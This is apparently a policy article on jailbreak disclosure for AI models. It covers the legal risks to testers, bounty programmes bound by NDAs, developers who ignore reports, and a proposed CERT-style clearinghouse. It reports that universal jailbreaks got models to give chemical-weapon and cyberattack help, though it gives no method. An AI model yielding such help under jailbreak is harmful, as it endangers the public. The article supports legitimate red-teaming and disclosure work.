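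The first obstacle is legal, because looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the promises that protect security researchers often exclude jailbreaks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. The European code of practice offers some of this protection. Its signatories agree not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, but a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by accident may not count as an evaluator.

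OpenAI and Anthropic both pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and accept grading by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that someone who finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival.

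By contrast, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to its products' feedback buttons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method or track a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceX's AI division was then called, about a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

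Developers may have a reason not to answer reports, because a written record that they knew about a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. They also grade the reports, and a company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has an interest in grading them as minor. Outside pressure can change how a developer handles reports, as it did after the Fable 5 case, when Anthropic opened a channel for hacking jailbreaks. Anyone can report through it without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, and Anthropic has no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons.

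Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately. They think NDAs should still cover working prompts and harmful outputs, but should let researchers inform governments and other developers, and describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and, ideally, allow appeals to an independent expert.

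Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this work. It would check who the researchers were, grade each report, notify all affected companies and the relevant governments together, and allow limited time for a repair. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how long repairs took. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

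The comparison with software has limits. A software flaw usually has a specific fix, and publishing the flaw afterward does little harm to people who have updated. But a developer may block one wording of a jailbreak and leave the tactic working, so publication could still help attackers. A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every major model would also be a tempting target for thieves. These are reasons to publish fewer details, but not to ignore reports or stop one company from warning another.

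Outside reports matter even for the best-defended models. FAR.AI's leaderboard listed no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.
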